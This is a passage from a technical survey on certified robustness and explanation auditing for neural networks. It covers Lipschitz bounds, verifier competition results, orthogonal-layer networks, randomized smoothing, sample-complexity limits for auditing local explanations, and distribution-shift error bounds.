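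This product is exact only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most. Virmaux and Scaman's SeqLip method corrects for poor alignment. In an idealized case with very wide layers and independent random directions, it lowers the bound by a factor of about π for each pair of neighboring layers, or nearly 30,000 for a ten-layer network. Residual connections can also make the bound very large. A block that computes x + g(x) has a bound of 1 plus the Lipschitz constant of g, so 30 blocks in which g has constant 1 give a bound of 2³⁰, about a billion.

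The usual algorithm for computing the spectral norm of one layer, power iteration, repeatedly multiplies a vector by W and its transpose. Brau and colleagues point out that it approaches the norm from below, although Luo and colleagues describe the result as an upper-bound estimate. Stopping early therefore gives too small an L and too large a radius. Gram iteration avoids this problem by approaching the norm from above.

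**Semidefinite programs.** LipSDP, by Fazlyab and colleagues, uses the fact that a ReLU's slope is always between 0 and 1. If a unit's pre-activation changes by Δz, its output changes by some Δa with

Δa · (Δz − Δa) ≥ 0

The program finds the smallest t for which a weighted combination of these inequalities proves ‖Δf‖² ≤ t·‖Δx‖². The bound on the slope is then √t, which is 2 in the example because the inequalities allow the second unit to be on while the first is off, giving a slope of −2. No input produces that pattern, but LipSDP does not use the constants b that rule it out. The program's matrix has a row for each input coordinate and each hidden unit, so large networks require a lot of computation.

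**Bound propagation** carries a range for each value through the network, layer by layer. Inputs between −0.1 and 1.1 give pre-activations from −0.1 to 1.1 for the first unit and from −1.1 to 0.1 for the second. Either unit could be on or off, so the method can only place the slope between −2 and 1, which gives a Lipschitz bound of 2. For inputs between 0.2 and 0.8, the first unit is always on and the second always off, so the method gives the exact slope, 1.

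Ranges become too wide when the method does not track how values depend on one another. Durand (2025), in *Over-Approximating Neural Networks for Verification, Robustness, and Explainability*, gives a minimal example. If x lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic places x − x between −1 and 1, though it is always 0. More refined versions use linear formulas instead of ranges, but Durand notes that the bounds still tend to be imprecise, particularly for networks not trained for robustness.

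**Mixed-integer programs.** Jordan and Dimakis (2020) developed LipMIP, which finds the largest gradient with a mixed-integer program, the kind Dethise and Canini used for their maps. In the two-unit network, it would exclude the impossible pattern and return 1. According to Luo and colleagues, LipMIP gives exact Lipschitz constants on a bounded set of inputs for two non-Euclidean distances, but it can handle only small networks.

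**Sampling.** The CLEVER method measures gradient norms at random points in the ball and uses extreme value theory to estimate the maximum. The estimate is often close, but it can be too low, so it isn't a certificate. Suppose the gradient norm is 40 in regions that fill 0.01 percent of the ball, and 1 elsewhere. A sample of 1,000 points misses the steep regions about 90 percent of the time. When that happens and m = 2, the estimated radius is 2, although the true constant gives only 0.05.

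### What complete verifiers manage

Verifiers, like those used for verified explanations, can certify a prediction without calculating L. They test whether the class can change within a distance ε of the input. Given enough time, a complete verifier will find either a proof or a counterexample. Repeating the test with different values of ε narrows down the largest distance within which the class stays the same.

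Verification researchers compare their tools at a yearly competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. The time limits for a benchmark's questions may total at most six hours, which allows an average of 3.6 minutes each for 100 questions. Tools earn 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one. Usually nobody knows the right answer beforehand. If tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a valid counterexample.

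α,β-CROWN won, followed by NeuralSAT and PyRAT. α,β-CROWN combines bound propagation on a graphics processor with the case-splitting search described earlier. Its developers report that a new technique for discarding parts of the search more than halved the total running time on one difficult family of problems, which involves proving that control systems are stable.

In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on networks from the competition, using up to 1,000 images for each combination of network and ε, the largest allowed change to any pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

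| Network | Units | ε | Proved stable | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST, 2 layers | 512 | 0.03 | 29.6% | 70.0% | 0.4% |
| MNIST, 2 layers | 512 | 0.05 | 9.7% | 88.7% | 1.6% |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 1,024 | 0.03 | 55.9% | 36.7% | 7.3% |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 1,024 | 0.05 | 17.3% | 63.1% | 19.7% |
| MNIST, 6 layers | 1,536 | 0.03 | 47.9% | 37.3% | 14.9% |
| MNIST, 6 layers | 1,536 | 0.05 | 12.1% | 60.4% | 27.5% |
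| CIFAR-10, base | 3,170 | 0.03 | 2.1% | 92.2% | 5.7% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 6,240 | 0.03 | 1.3% | 92.5% | 6.2% |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 6,770 | 0.03 | 1.4% | 93.8% | 4.9% |

The verifier settled most of these questions, but often by finding a counterexample. Raising ε from 0.03 to 0.05 cut the share that ended in a proof by more than two-thirds on every MNIST network, and the verifier left more questions undecided on the deeper ones. Very few predictions of the three CIFAR-10 networks were stable at this distance, even though all three had been trained against attacks. Network size alone doesn't decide the outcome. The verified explanations described earlier came from networks with up to about 230,000 ReLUs, but those networks had been trained in a way that made them easier to verify.

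Each input that arrives during use needs its own proof, but Brau and colleagues consider complete verification too slow to run in real time on networks of interesting size.

### Networks with a known global constant

Designers can instead limit the Lipschitz constant before training. If no layer increases the distance between any two of its inputs, the whole network doesn't either, so its global constant is at most 1. The product of layer norms is then a useful bound, particularly if the layers also don't shrink distances. Orthogonal matrices, such as rotations and reflections, preserve every length, so most designs use matrices that are orthogonal or close to it.

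Ordinary training would soon destroy this property. Brau and colleagues describe several ways to maintain it:

- **Penalties** add a cost for departing from orthogonality. The weights end up near the orthogonal matrices, but "near" doesn't give a strict bound.
- **Parameterization** trains an unrestricted matrix θ and calculates the weights with a formula such as W = exp(θ − θᵀ), which always gives an orthogonal matrix. In the 2 × 2 case, θ − θᵀ contains a single free number, and W is a rotation by that angle.
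- **Manifold optimization** changes the training algorithm so that each step leads from one orthogonal matrix to another.

ReLUs fit poorly into such networks because they replace negative values with zero, which shortens the vector. Many designs instead use a function that sorts small groups of values. For a pair, it outputs the larger value followed by the smaller. Sorting preserves the vector's length and keeps the network piecewise linear.

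A known Lipschitz constant certifies only a small radius if the margin is tiny, so training also has to enlarge the margins. For a network with constant 1 and a target radius ε, a common loss adds a penalty when the correct class leads by less than √2·ε. This penalty can lower ordinary accuracy, especially when the target radius is large.

Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, which fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The other network had a Lipschitz constant of 1, a margin of only 0.34, and a corresponding certified radius of about 0.24. Its prediction was stable over more than three times the distance at which the ResNet's prediction changed, even though its margin was 30 times smaller.

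Researchers usually compare such networks by certified robust accuracy, the share of test examples that the network classifies correctly and certifies at a chosen radius. At radius 0, this is ordinary accuracy, or clean accuracy. Most earlier networks of this type had at most 32 million parameters and did poorly on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled the approach to between 1 and 2 billion parameters in *LipNeXt*. On ImageNet, their design improved certified accuracy over earlier Lipschitz networks by up to 8 percent at a Euclidean radius of 1. It also set records for clean and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

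LipNeXt uses manifold optimization, with a shortcut that adds at most five matrix multiplications to each update. Most image networks combine neighboring pixels with convolutions, but LipNeXt instead shifts some channels by one position and uses orthogonal matrices to mix them with the others. This design follows from a proof by Hu and colleagues that a single-channel convolution with wraparound at the edges preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter can only shift the image and flip its sign.

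More training data also helps. Brau and colleagues cite gains of up to 8 percent in certified accuracy from artificially generated images, and a CIFAR-10 study in which each doubling of the training set added about 5 percent. Each further gain of that size therefore requires twice as much data.

These networks matter for unfamiliar inputs because their Lipschitz constant holds everywhere. One ordinary run on a new input gives the margin, and dividing the margin by √2 gives a certified radius for that input. This works even if nobody has examined the input's neighborhood and the input doesn't resemble the training data. A system can also refuse to answer if the radius is too small. A design called GloRo does this with an extra "abstain" class, which the network outputs whenever it cannot certify the prediction at the chosen radius.

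The guarantee still depends on correct software. Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in GloRo's reference implementation. In one demonstration, it certified 98.42 percent of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although an even larger share had adversarial examples within that distance. Rounding can also affect the guarantee. LipNeXt trains with low-precision arithmetic, so Brau and colleagues caution that its Lipschitz constant depends on the numerical accuracy of the whole process.

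Randomized smoothing gives a similar guarantee for almost any existing classifier. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input and returns the class that wins the most votes. If the top two classes have probabilities p_A and p_B under this noise, the certified radius is

(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability to the matching point on the standard normal curve. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. Brau and colleagues show that this is another Lipschitz certificate, because smoothing limits the slope of Φ⁻¹(p) to 1/σ whatever the original classifier looks like. The probabilities come from a finite number of votes, however, so the guarantee holds with high confidence instead of certainty, and each prediction needs many runs. It also applies only to the smoothed classifier and not to the original one.

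### The difficulty with attention

Standard attention layers have no finite global Lipschitz constant. Because their averaging weights change with the input, their slope can grow without limit.

Two tokens are enough to show this. Suppose each is a single number, x₁ and x₂, and all the layer's weight matrices equal 1. The output for the first token is

x₁ + (x₂ − x₁) · σ(x₁(x₂ − x₁))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). At x₁ = 0, the slope with respect to x₁ is 1/2 + x₂²/4. It is 1.5 when x₂ = 2 and 25.5 when x₂ = 10, and no single L is large enough for every x₂.

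A finite bound exists if the inputs stay within a ball. One bound that Luo and colleagues list contains the factor n(n + 1) for n tokens, which is about a million for 1,000 tokens. A later bound grows only in proportion to √n, but it still increases with the size of the inputs. Layer normalization adds another problem because it divides by a number that can be close to zero.

Researchers have also changed the attention formula, for example by comparing tokens by their squared distance instead of their dot product. The Lipschitz constant then no longer depends on the magnitude of the input, but the bound on it still grows with the length of the text. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

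Text also needs a different notion of distance. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained convolutional text classifiers whose scores change by a limited amount with each character inserted, deleted or replaced, so the certified radius is a number of edits. But a few edits can reverse a sentence's meaning. Deleting "not " from "This movie is not bad" takes four, and a classifier whose prediction stays the same within four edits will get one of the two sentences wrong.

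### Stable but wrong predictions

A stable prediction can still be wrong, even when its certified radius is very large. Suppose a classifier has the score f(x) = x, with a global Lipschitz constant of 1, and answers "positive" when the score is above zero. All its training inputs lie between −1 and 1, where this rule is correct, but the correct answer for inputs above 10 is "negative". At x = 50, the classifier answers "positive" with a certified radius of 50. The certificate is valid because the classifier gives the same answer for every input between 0 and 100, but that answer is wrong for nine-tenths of this range.

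No training input in this example can have a radius above 1, so the unfamiliar input has a far larger radius than any familiar one. The radius measures the distance from the input to a change in the classifier's answer, and that distance can be large in regions where the classifier has learned nothing.

Certified robust accuracy accounts for correctness only because test examples come with labels, which inputs in actual use lack. Brau and colleagues note that certifying correctness would require access to the true answer when the input arrives, and that no current method comes close to this.

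### Violations that are not errors

The opposite problem occurs when a verifier reports a violation even though the network's new answer is reasonable. Afzal and colleagues show a handwritten 0 that the verifier altered until the network classified it as a 6. The altered image also looks like a 6, so an expert might accept either answer.

To estimate how often this happens, the researchers used other classifiers in place of an expert, nine for MNIST and 13 for CIFAR-10. They counted a label as acceptable if about 30 percent of these classifiers chose it. The verifier had found 695 counterexamples for the two-layer MNIST network at ε = 0.03, and the network's label was acceptable for 48 of them.

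The researchers then checked these images themselves. They disagreed with the group on 13 of the 48 and accepted 44 others that the group had rejected. In their view, 79 of the 695 reported violations (11.4 percent) were not errors. For one CIFAR-10 network, the figure was 35 of 615 (5.7 percent). These judgments are the researchers' own, not those of independent experts, and some of the digits are ambiguous. The group of classifiers was a poor substitute for human judgment, since it missed more than half of the answers the researchers accepted on MNIST.

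Afzal and colleagues also let the network choose any label they considered acceptable for the original image, and had the verifier search only for other labels. The number of MNIST images with a proof of stability rose only from 294 to 307, and the verifier still found counterexamples for 682. Manual inspection showed that 22 of these counterexamples were not errors. Most images with a questionable counterexample therefore also had a genuine one nearby, so the network was not robust around them even where the first reported violation was not an error.

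## Sampling tests of explanations, and whether they combine

Calculating a linear region or a Lipschitz bound requires the network's weights, which companies often keep secret. A rejected job applicant may see only the decision and an explanation from the company, which has an interest in making its decisions look fair. Outsiders can still pool many such cases and test the explanations against them.

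### What an outside auditor can measure

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg study this situation for classifiers with two classes. Their auditor has a random sample of inputs, with the model's prediction and the company's explanation (R, g) for each. The auditor cannot query the model on any other input.

Suppose a company explains a decision with the rule "we accept applicants who have a degree and at least five years of experience". R is the set of applicants who meet both conditions, and g is the constant "accept". If 200 of 10,000 sampled applicants fall in R, the estimated local mass is 2 percent. If the company rejected 10 of those 200, the estimated local loss is 5 percent. Local loss is the probability that g is wrong about a random input from R:

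local loss at x = P(g(x′) ≠ f(x′), given that x′ is in R)

To judge a whole set of explanations, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg choose a threshold γ and measure the share of inputs whose explanations have a local loss of at least γ. The average loss would be less informative, because an average of 5 percent could mean that every explanation is wrong 5 percent of the time or that one in twenty is always wrong. They call the smallest local mass of any explanation the locality, λ.

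### The number of samples an audit needs

Their main theorem gives a sample size at which an audit can fail. Let ε be the larger of the auditor's two tolerances, one for the estimated share and one for the threshold. For any auditor and almost any data distribution with continuous features, there is a classifier and an explainer with locality λ such that, with

n ≤ c₀ / (ε · λ^(1 − c₁ε))

samples, the auditor's estimate misses the allowed range with probability at least 1/3. Here c₀ and c₁ are fixed constants. For small ε the exponent is close to 1, so the required sample grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ.

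Small regions make auditing hard because few sampled inputs fall inside them, but this alone doesn't prove the bound. With 10,000 samples, a region of mass λ = 10⁻⁶ will probably contain no sampled input except the one it explains. But if all regions have this mass, one sampled input will fall in another's region in about 100 cases, and these cases give a rough estimate of the average local loss.

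The proof therefore uses classifiers for which the average reveals nothing useful. It divides the input space into boxes with a mass of about λ, and the explainer always claims that the model answers +1 throughout the box. In fact, the model answers −1 in some randomly chosen cells of each box. A simplified version compares two cases:

- In case A, the explanation is wrong on 10 percent of the inputs in half of the boxes and on 30 percent in the other half.
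- In case B, it is wrong on 20 percent of the inputs in every box.

With a threshold of 25 percent, half of the explanations fail in case A and none fail in case B. An auditor who sees one point in each box finds an error 20 percent of the time in both cases, and so can't tell them apart. Seeing two points in the same box would help a little, because both are errors 5 percent of the time in case A and 4 percent in case B.

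The full proof uses longer lists of error rates that also match for pairs, triples and larger groups of points. With both tolerances at 0.01, each list has 24 entries. In one list 12 entries exceed the threshold, and in the other 13 do. Fewer than 24 points in a box give no information about which list is in use, and at the stated sample size no box is likely to contain 24.

A simple procedure comes close to this limit. The auditor sets some of the inputs aside, uses the rest of the sample to count errors in their regions, and reports the share of regions with an error rate above γ. Apart from logarithmic factors, this takes

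1/ε₂² + 1/(λ · γ² · ε₁²)

samples, where ε₂ is the tolerance for the share and ε₁ the relative tolerance for the threshold. The requirement again grows with 1/λ.

The constants in this guarantee are large. The formula in the proof gives about 2.5 million samples for 95 percent confidence when every region has a local mass of at least 10 percent, γ is 0.2 and both tolerances are 0.1. Yet 10,000 samples would put about 1,000 or more in each region. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) reports an even larger gap for another sampling guarantee, which requires about 10¹¹ samples on the Adult census dataset, though about 1,000 were enough in practice.

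The lower bound is a worst-case result. Every auditor can be defeated by some classifier and explainer, but typical ones may be easier to check. The value of λ also depends only on the smallest region. If 99 percent of the explanations cover large regions, an auditor can test those even if it cannot test the rest.

*Learning Conditional Averages* (2026), which studies how to learn the average label around each point, further supports the negative result for constant explanations such as anchors. Günther and colleagues show that an anchor can still be informative, in their sense, to someone who knows that the model is a shallow decision tree, but not to someone who knows only that it is a decision tree.

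### Three spheres

The sample bound holds for any small λ, but it doesn't show how small λ is for real explanations. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg address this with a separate example in which accurate linear explanations must have tiny regions.

The data lie on three spheres with the same center and radii 1 − α, 1 and 1 + β, where α and β are very small. Each sphere is equally likely, and points are spread evenly over it. The classifier answers +1 on the inner and outer spheres and −1 on the middle one. An explanation consists of a ball R and a linear classifier g. For d ≥ 5 dimensions, every such explanation at a point on the outer sphere has

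local loss ≥ 1/6 or local mass ≤ 3^(1−d)

For d = 20, the second number is 3⁻¹⁹, or about 0.86 in a billion. An auditor would need more than a billion samples to expect one in a region that small.

In the proof, a ball with a larger mass than this must contain a wide cap of the middle sphere and a matching cap of one of its neighbors. Each point of the middle cap is paired with the point on the neighboring sphere that lies in the same direction from the center and has the opposite label. A linear classifier gets both right only if its flat boundary passes through the narrow gap between them. Because the spheres curve away from any flat boundary, this happens for at most a third of the pairs. The classifier mislabels at least one point in each remaining pair, so its error on the two caps is at least 1/3. The caps contain at least half of the ball's mass, so the local loss is at least 1/6.

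The example is artificial. For d = 20, the proof sets β to about 7 × 10⁻⁷ and α to about 1.7 × 10⁻¹², so the classes are almost touching everywhere. A simple rule, "answer −1 if the distance from the center is 1", also explains the classifier on all the data. The difficulty comes from requiring a linear function on a ball, as gradient explanations do.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect similar problems with real images. A gradient map that highlights the pixels of one photograph would hardly predict the class of other photographs, so its region probably contains almost none of them. Anchors for images cover altered pictures that look nothing like real ones. For tabular data with few columns, however, they consider anchors useful and possible to audit. They do not measure local mass on any dataset, but He and colleagues found that nearly every image has its own activation region, which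 also suggests low local mass for exact explanations of image networks.

### Auditors with more access

The sample bound does not apply to an auditor who has the weights. If R lies inside one activation region of a ReLU network, the auditor can calculate the network's affine function there and compare it with g, without needing any sampled input to fall in R. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users cannot audit explanations in high dimensions on their own, and that a third party with more access to the model would have to do it.

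*ExpProof* (2025) describes how a company can prove that it computed an explanation correctly while keeping its model's weights secret. The company first publishes a cryptographic commitment that fixes the weights. With each prediction, it provides a proof that the prediction came from those weights and that the explanation is a valid LIME solution for the same model. Users can therefore detect an invented explanation without a large sample. But the proof only shows that the company ran LIME correctly, and a correctly computed LIME explanation can still fit the model badly.

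### Explanations fitted to real examples

LIME can query the model on as many altered inputs as it needs. Other methods, such as MAPLE, fit each explanation to real examples and give more weight to those close to the input. Real examples are limited, so an explanation can match the ones it was fitted to and still fail on new ones.

Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020), in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, prove a bound on this failure. Their measure starts with a new input x from the data distribution. It then picks a random point x′ near x and uses the explanation for x′ to predict the model's output at x. The average squared error is

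E[(f(x) − g_x′(x))²]

This is called mirrored neighborhood fidelity, although lower values are better. The usual measure starts from a real input and tests its explanation on altered copies, which may be unrealistic. The mirrored version always tests explanations on real inputs.

Their theorem has the form

error on new inputs ≤ error on the m examples + constant · ρ · C · ln m

C measures the complexity of the simple functions and typically shrinks like 1/√m. The factor ρ measures how little the neighborhoods of the examples overlap. ρ is 1 if the neighborhoods are all the same and √m if none overlap, in which case it cancels the benefit of more data and the bound is useless.

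In a simple setting from Li and colleagues, ρ equals 1/√Λ, where Λ is the local mass of each neighborhood. The product ρ · C then shrinks like 1/√(mΛ), where mΛ is the expected number of examples in a neighborhood, the same quantity that limits the outside auditor. With 10,000 examples and neighborhoods that each cover 1 percent of the data, mΛ is 100. If each neighborhood covers only one ten-thousandth of the data, mΛ is 1 and the product is ten times as large.

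In *A learning theoretic perspective on local explainability*, a plain-language summary of this work, Nagarajan and Li (2021) conclude that explanations that accurately fit all the training data in large neighborhoods are likely to fit unseen data better. Larger neighborhoods are harder to fit accurately, because a simple function then has to match more of the model.

Li and colleagues tested this trade-off on several small regression datasets, using linear functions to explain neural networks. At suitable neighborhood widths, ρ grew only about as fast as m^0.2 and the explanations remained reasonably accurate. At that rate, ten times as many examples roughly halve ρ · C. In most cases, wider neighborhoods also reduced the gap between the error on the examples and the error on new inputs. The error on the examples rose steadily with width, while the error on new inputs fell over part of the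 range.

This guarantee assumes that new inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution as the examples, so it doesn't cover inputs from a changed distribution. It also requires separate data for training the model and choosing the neighborhoods. Because it limits only the average error, explanations for a rare group of inputs can be poor without affecting the average much. Li and colleagues note that for images, practical neighborhoods hardly overlap, which makes the bound trivial.

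A second theorem bounds the model's error on new data, measured against the correct answers, by four times its training error plus terms for the explanations' error and complexity. So a model should predict well on new data from the same distribution if it fits its training data and simple functions can match it over wide neighborhoods.

### Trust regions from queries

Dhurandhar and colleagues also test explanations by sampling, but they choose the test points themselves. Their search for the largest box on which an explanation stays accurate works as follows:

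1. Query the model at up to Q random points in a box around the input, and compare its outputs with the explanation.
2. If the error is within the chosen limit at every point, try a larger box. Otherwise, try one halfway between the failed box and the last one that passed.
3. Repeat this a fixed number of times and return the largest box that passed.

Suppose the two-unit network from earlier, f(x) = max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 1), is explained at the input 0.8 by g(x) = x, with an error limit of 0.25. Beyond x = 1, the error is 2x − 2, which reaches the limit at x = 1.125. The largest valid box therefore extends 0.325 to each side of the input.

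If the algorithm tries 0.4 instead, 9.4 percent of the box breaks the limit, and 100 uniform samples will almost certainly include a violation. If it tries 0.33, only about 0.8 percent of the box breaks the limit, and 100 samples will contain no violation nearly half the time, but the worst error in the box is then only 0.26.

The guarantee allows for such near misses. Let p be the share of the box where the error is within ε of its worst value. With Q uniform samples, the largest error found is within ε of the worst one with probability at least

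1 − e^(−Qp)

10,000 samples are almost certain to be enough if p is 0.1 percent, but the guaranteed probability is only about 10 percent if p is 0.001 percent. Nobody knows p for a black-box model, so Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate it from the sampled errors, which makes the stated probability an estimate too. Two variants of the search pick random points in the box and then sample from Gaussian distributions around them. The better variant concentrates on areas where the explanation fits worst.

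The guarantee therefore applies to the distribution the algorithm samples from, either uniform or Gaussian, which is unrelated to the data. An advantage is that a valid box stays valid when the mix of inputs changes. But you can't tell from the guarantee how many real inputs will fall in the box.

That number may be very small in high dimensions. In one test, the model had three linear pieces, and the central one extended from −2 to 2 in each of d dimensions. The largest valid box extended only 1/d from the input in each direction. For d = 10, this box fills about 10⁻¹³ of the central piece's volume. With 10,000 queries, two versions of the search found the correct half-width of 0.1, but the third averaged 0.117, so it certified boxes that were too large. With ten queries, the adaptive version averaged 0.142.

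The method was more useful on HELOC, a credit dataset with 23 features. Dhurandhar and colleagues certified LIME explanations for some applicants and reused them for others, which cut queries by about 80 percent. They counted an applicant as covered if the most important 60 percent of the features were within the certified box, so many covered applicants had other features outside it. The reused explanations still met the accuracy limit in most cases, but the box guarantee doesn't explain that result.

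A known Lipschitz constant guarantees a smaller region. If the model has constant L, and g is linear with weights α and matches the model exactly at x, the error of g at distance r is at most (‖α‖ + L) · r. In the two-unit example, ‖α‖ and L are both 1, so the error stays within 0.25 up to a distance of 0.125. Computing this distance takes no queries, but it understates the true limit, which is 0.325.

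### Exact explanations that do not combine

Explanations that are each accurate on their own region may not combine into a single explanation of the model. The exact affine functions of a ReLU network never conflict, because both functions equal the network wherever two regions meet. But many explanations describe inputs in simpler terms, and the model may give different outputs for two inputs with the same description.

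*Separation and Gluing of Explanations on Sites of Dynamical Systems* (Wang, 2026) analyzes this problem. In the simplest case, an explanation is a function that assigns one output to each description. Suppose the inputs are the numbers from −2 to −1 and from 1 to 2, and the model outputs 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. If explanations may refer only to |x|, "the output is always 0" is exact on the negative inputs and "the output is always 1" on the positive ones, but no rule based on |x| alone is exact on both.

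These two regions don't overlap, so comparing the explanations where regions overlap wouldn't reveal this conflict. *SEAM* (2026), a method for scientific machine learning, makes such comparisons and reports the size of the disagreement on each overlap.

Wang gives an exact condition for when explanations of models without internal memory combine, assuming that everything is continuous and the inputs form a closed and bounded set. Exact explanations that agree on their overlaps always combine unless some description covers separate groups of inputs and nearby descriptions are split the same way. In the example, every value of |x| covers one negative and one positive input, so agreement on overlaps does not guarantee that the explanations combine.

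### Approximate explanations and the triangle

Most explanations are only approximate, so we allow a tolerance of ε. An explanation is acceptable on a region if, for every input in the region, its output for that input's description is within ε of the model's output. Several regions are compatible if a single explanation is acceptable on all of them.

Wang proves that if outputs have k dimensions and every group of k + 1 regions is compatible, then all the regions are compatible. The proof assumes that explanations have no memory and that outputs lie in a convex set. For a given description, an output is acceptable in a region if it is within ε of every output the model gives there for that description. These acceptable outputs form a convex set. By Helly's theorem, published in 1923, if every k + 1 sets in a finite family of convex sets in k dimensions share a point, then all the sets do.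 The explanation can use that point as its output for the description.

Checking smaller groups is not enough. Suppose a model gives each patient two risk scores (k = 2), and an explanation may describe patients only as "adult with a fever". For such patients, the model outputs (0, 0) at clinic A, (1, 0) at clinic B and (0.5, 0.87) at clinic C. These points form a triangle with sides of length 1. The table shows how far some possible explanations are from each output.

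| Explanation's output | Distance to A | Distance to B | Distance to C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Midpoint of A and B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Midpoint of A and C | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Midpoint of B and C | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Center of the triangle | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

With a tolerance of 0.55, each pair of clinics has an acceptable explanation at its midpoint. No single output is acceptable for all three, because even the best choice, the center, is 1/√3 ≈ 0.577 away from each. An auditor who checked every pair, but not all three together, would miss this conflict. In a talk the following month, *Gluing Explanations in Projective Interpretability* (2026), Wang says more generally that the conflict occurs for an equilateral triangle with side s when the tolerance is between s/2 and s/√3.

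The required group size depends on the type of output. Pairs are enough for exact class labels and for a single number. For probabilities over k classes, the size is k, because the probabilities sum to 1, so only k − 1 of them can vary freely. With 100 regions and a ten-class model, there are 4,950 pairs but about 17 trillion groups of ten. An auditor who has all the outputs for a description can skip the group checks and find the smallest ball that contains those outputs. A single explanation is acceptable everywhere if that ball's radius is at most ε for every description.

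The tolerance in this theorem limits the worst error, so a good average fit, like the one in Li and colleagues' bound, doesn't satisfy its conditions. The theorem also doesn't guarantee continuity, so the combined explanation may change abruptly between similar descriptions. Wang leaves open how often such conflicts occur in real models and suggests experiments on transformers.

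## Error bounds under distribution shift

The sampling bounds of Li and colleagues assume that new inputs come from the same distribution, P, as the examples. If the model in use receives inputs from a different distribution, Q, local guarantees can still limit the error. A coverage bound depends on how often inputs from Q land in certified neighborhoods. A transport bound depends on how far the inputs have moved and how quickly the loss can rise along the way.

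### Coverage

Let C be the set of inputs inside at least one certified neighborhood. An error under Q happens either inside C or outside it, and errors outside C cannot be more common than inputs outside C. Therefore

error under Q ≤ Q(error inside C) + Q(outside C)

where Q(…) means the probability under Q.

The classifier gives the same answer throughout a certified neighborhood. If the true label is also constant within each neighborhood, the classifier is right about the whole neighborhood whenever it is right about the center. The first term is then the probability that an input falls in a neighborhood whose center the classifier got wrong.

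Suppose Q gives C a probability of 0.3 and the classifier is right at every center. The bound is 0 + 0.7 = 0.7. The true error could be anything from 0 to 0.7, because the certificates don't cover inputs outside C. Guaranteeing at most 1 percent error would require coverage of at least 99 percent. A system could remove the second term by not answering outside C, but it would then answer only 30 percent of its inputs.

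The assumption about true labels can fail, as it did for the digit classifier that Tramèr and colleagues attacked within its certified neighborhoods. If 5 percent of all inputs from Q lie inside C but have a true label different from the center's label, the bound in the example rises to 0.75.

### Volume and probability

It is tempting to judge coverage by the size of the neighborhoods. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values between 0 and 1, so it is a point in a cube with 3,072 dimensions. Suppose someone certified a box of half-width 8/255 around each of the 50,000 training images. (This is generous, since Afzal and colleagues could prove very few CIFAR-10 predictions stable at almost that distance.) Each side of a box has length 16/255, or about 0.063, so together the boxes fill at most

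50,000 × (16/255)³⁰⁷² ≈ 10⁻³⁶⁸⁹

of the cube.

This number is almost useless for estimating coverage. Coverage may be 1 if Q consists of training images with a little added noise, but it may be 0 for new photographs, since an input has to be within 8/255 of some training image in all 3,072 values. A large volume can also be misleading. For example, images whose top left pixel has a red value below 0.5 fill half the cube, but pictures with a white background might never land there.

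The relevant quantity is the probability of C under Q, which must be measured on inputs from Q. These inputs don't need labels. If 300 of 1,000 independent inputs from Q fall in C, coverage is about 0.3, give or take 0.03.

### Transport

Coverage treats an input just outside every neighborhood as a possible error, however close it is. A transport bound instead takes account of distance. The Wasserstein-1 distance between P and Q is the smallest average distance that probability has to travel to turn one into the other:

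W₁(P, Q) = min over all matchings of the average of ‖x − x′‖

A matching pairs inputs x from P with inputs x′ from Q. If P has half its probability at 0 and half at 1, and Q has half at 0.1 and half at 1.3, the best matching moves the halves by 0.1 and 0.3, so the distance is the average, 0.2.

To bound the error, suppose that each example keeps its label when it moves. Suppose also that, for any fixed label, the loss rises by at most L per unit of distance. For a matched pair with label y,

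loss(x′, y) ≤ loss(x, y) + L · ‖x′ − x‖

Averaging over the best matching gives

risk under Q ≤ risk under P + L · W₁(P, Q)

where risk means average loss.

The error count cannot serve as the loss because it jumps from 0 to 1 at a decision boundary, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant L. A common substitute is a loss that is 0 when the correct class leads by at least γ, 1 when it doesn't lead, and linear in between. This loss is never below the error count. If γ is 0.5 and the lead changes by at most 2.5 per unit of distance, L is 2.5 / 0.5 = 5.

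If L = 5 and the risk under P is 0.04, a distance of 0.02 between P and Q adds 5 × 0.02 = 0.1 to the bound, so the risk under Q is at most 0.14. A distance of 0.3 adds 1.5, which makes the bound uninformative because the loss is capped at 1. The bound is informative here only for distances below 0.192.

P is usually known only through a sample, which adds another distance. *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) notes that in many dimensions, the distance between a distribution and N samples from it shrinks roughly like N^(−1/n), where n is the number of inputs. With three inputs, 1,000 times as much data cuts this distance to a tenth, but with 3,072 inputs, the same increase cuts it by only about 0.2 percent.

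### Slopes between the data points

The transport bound depends on L holding everywhere that the matching crosses. Slopes measured around training points are not enough, even if the measurements are exact. Consider a model with one input and the loss

loss(x) = 100·max(0, x − 1) − 100·max(0, x − 1.01)

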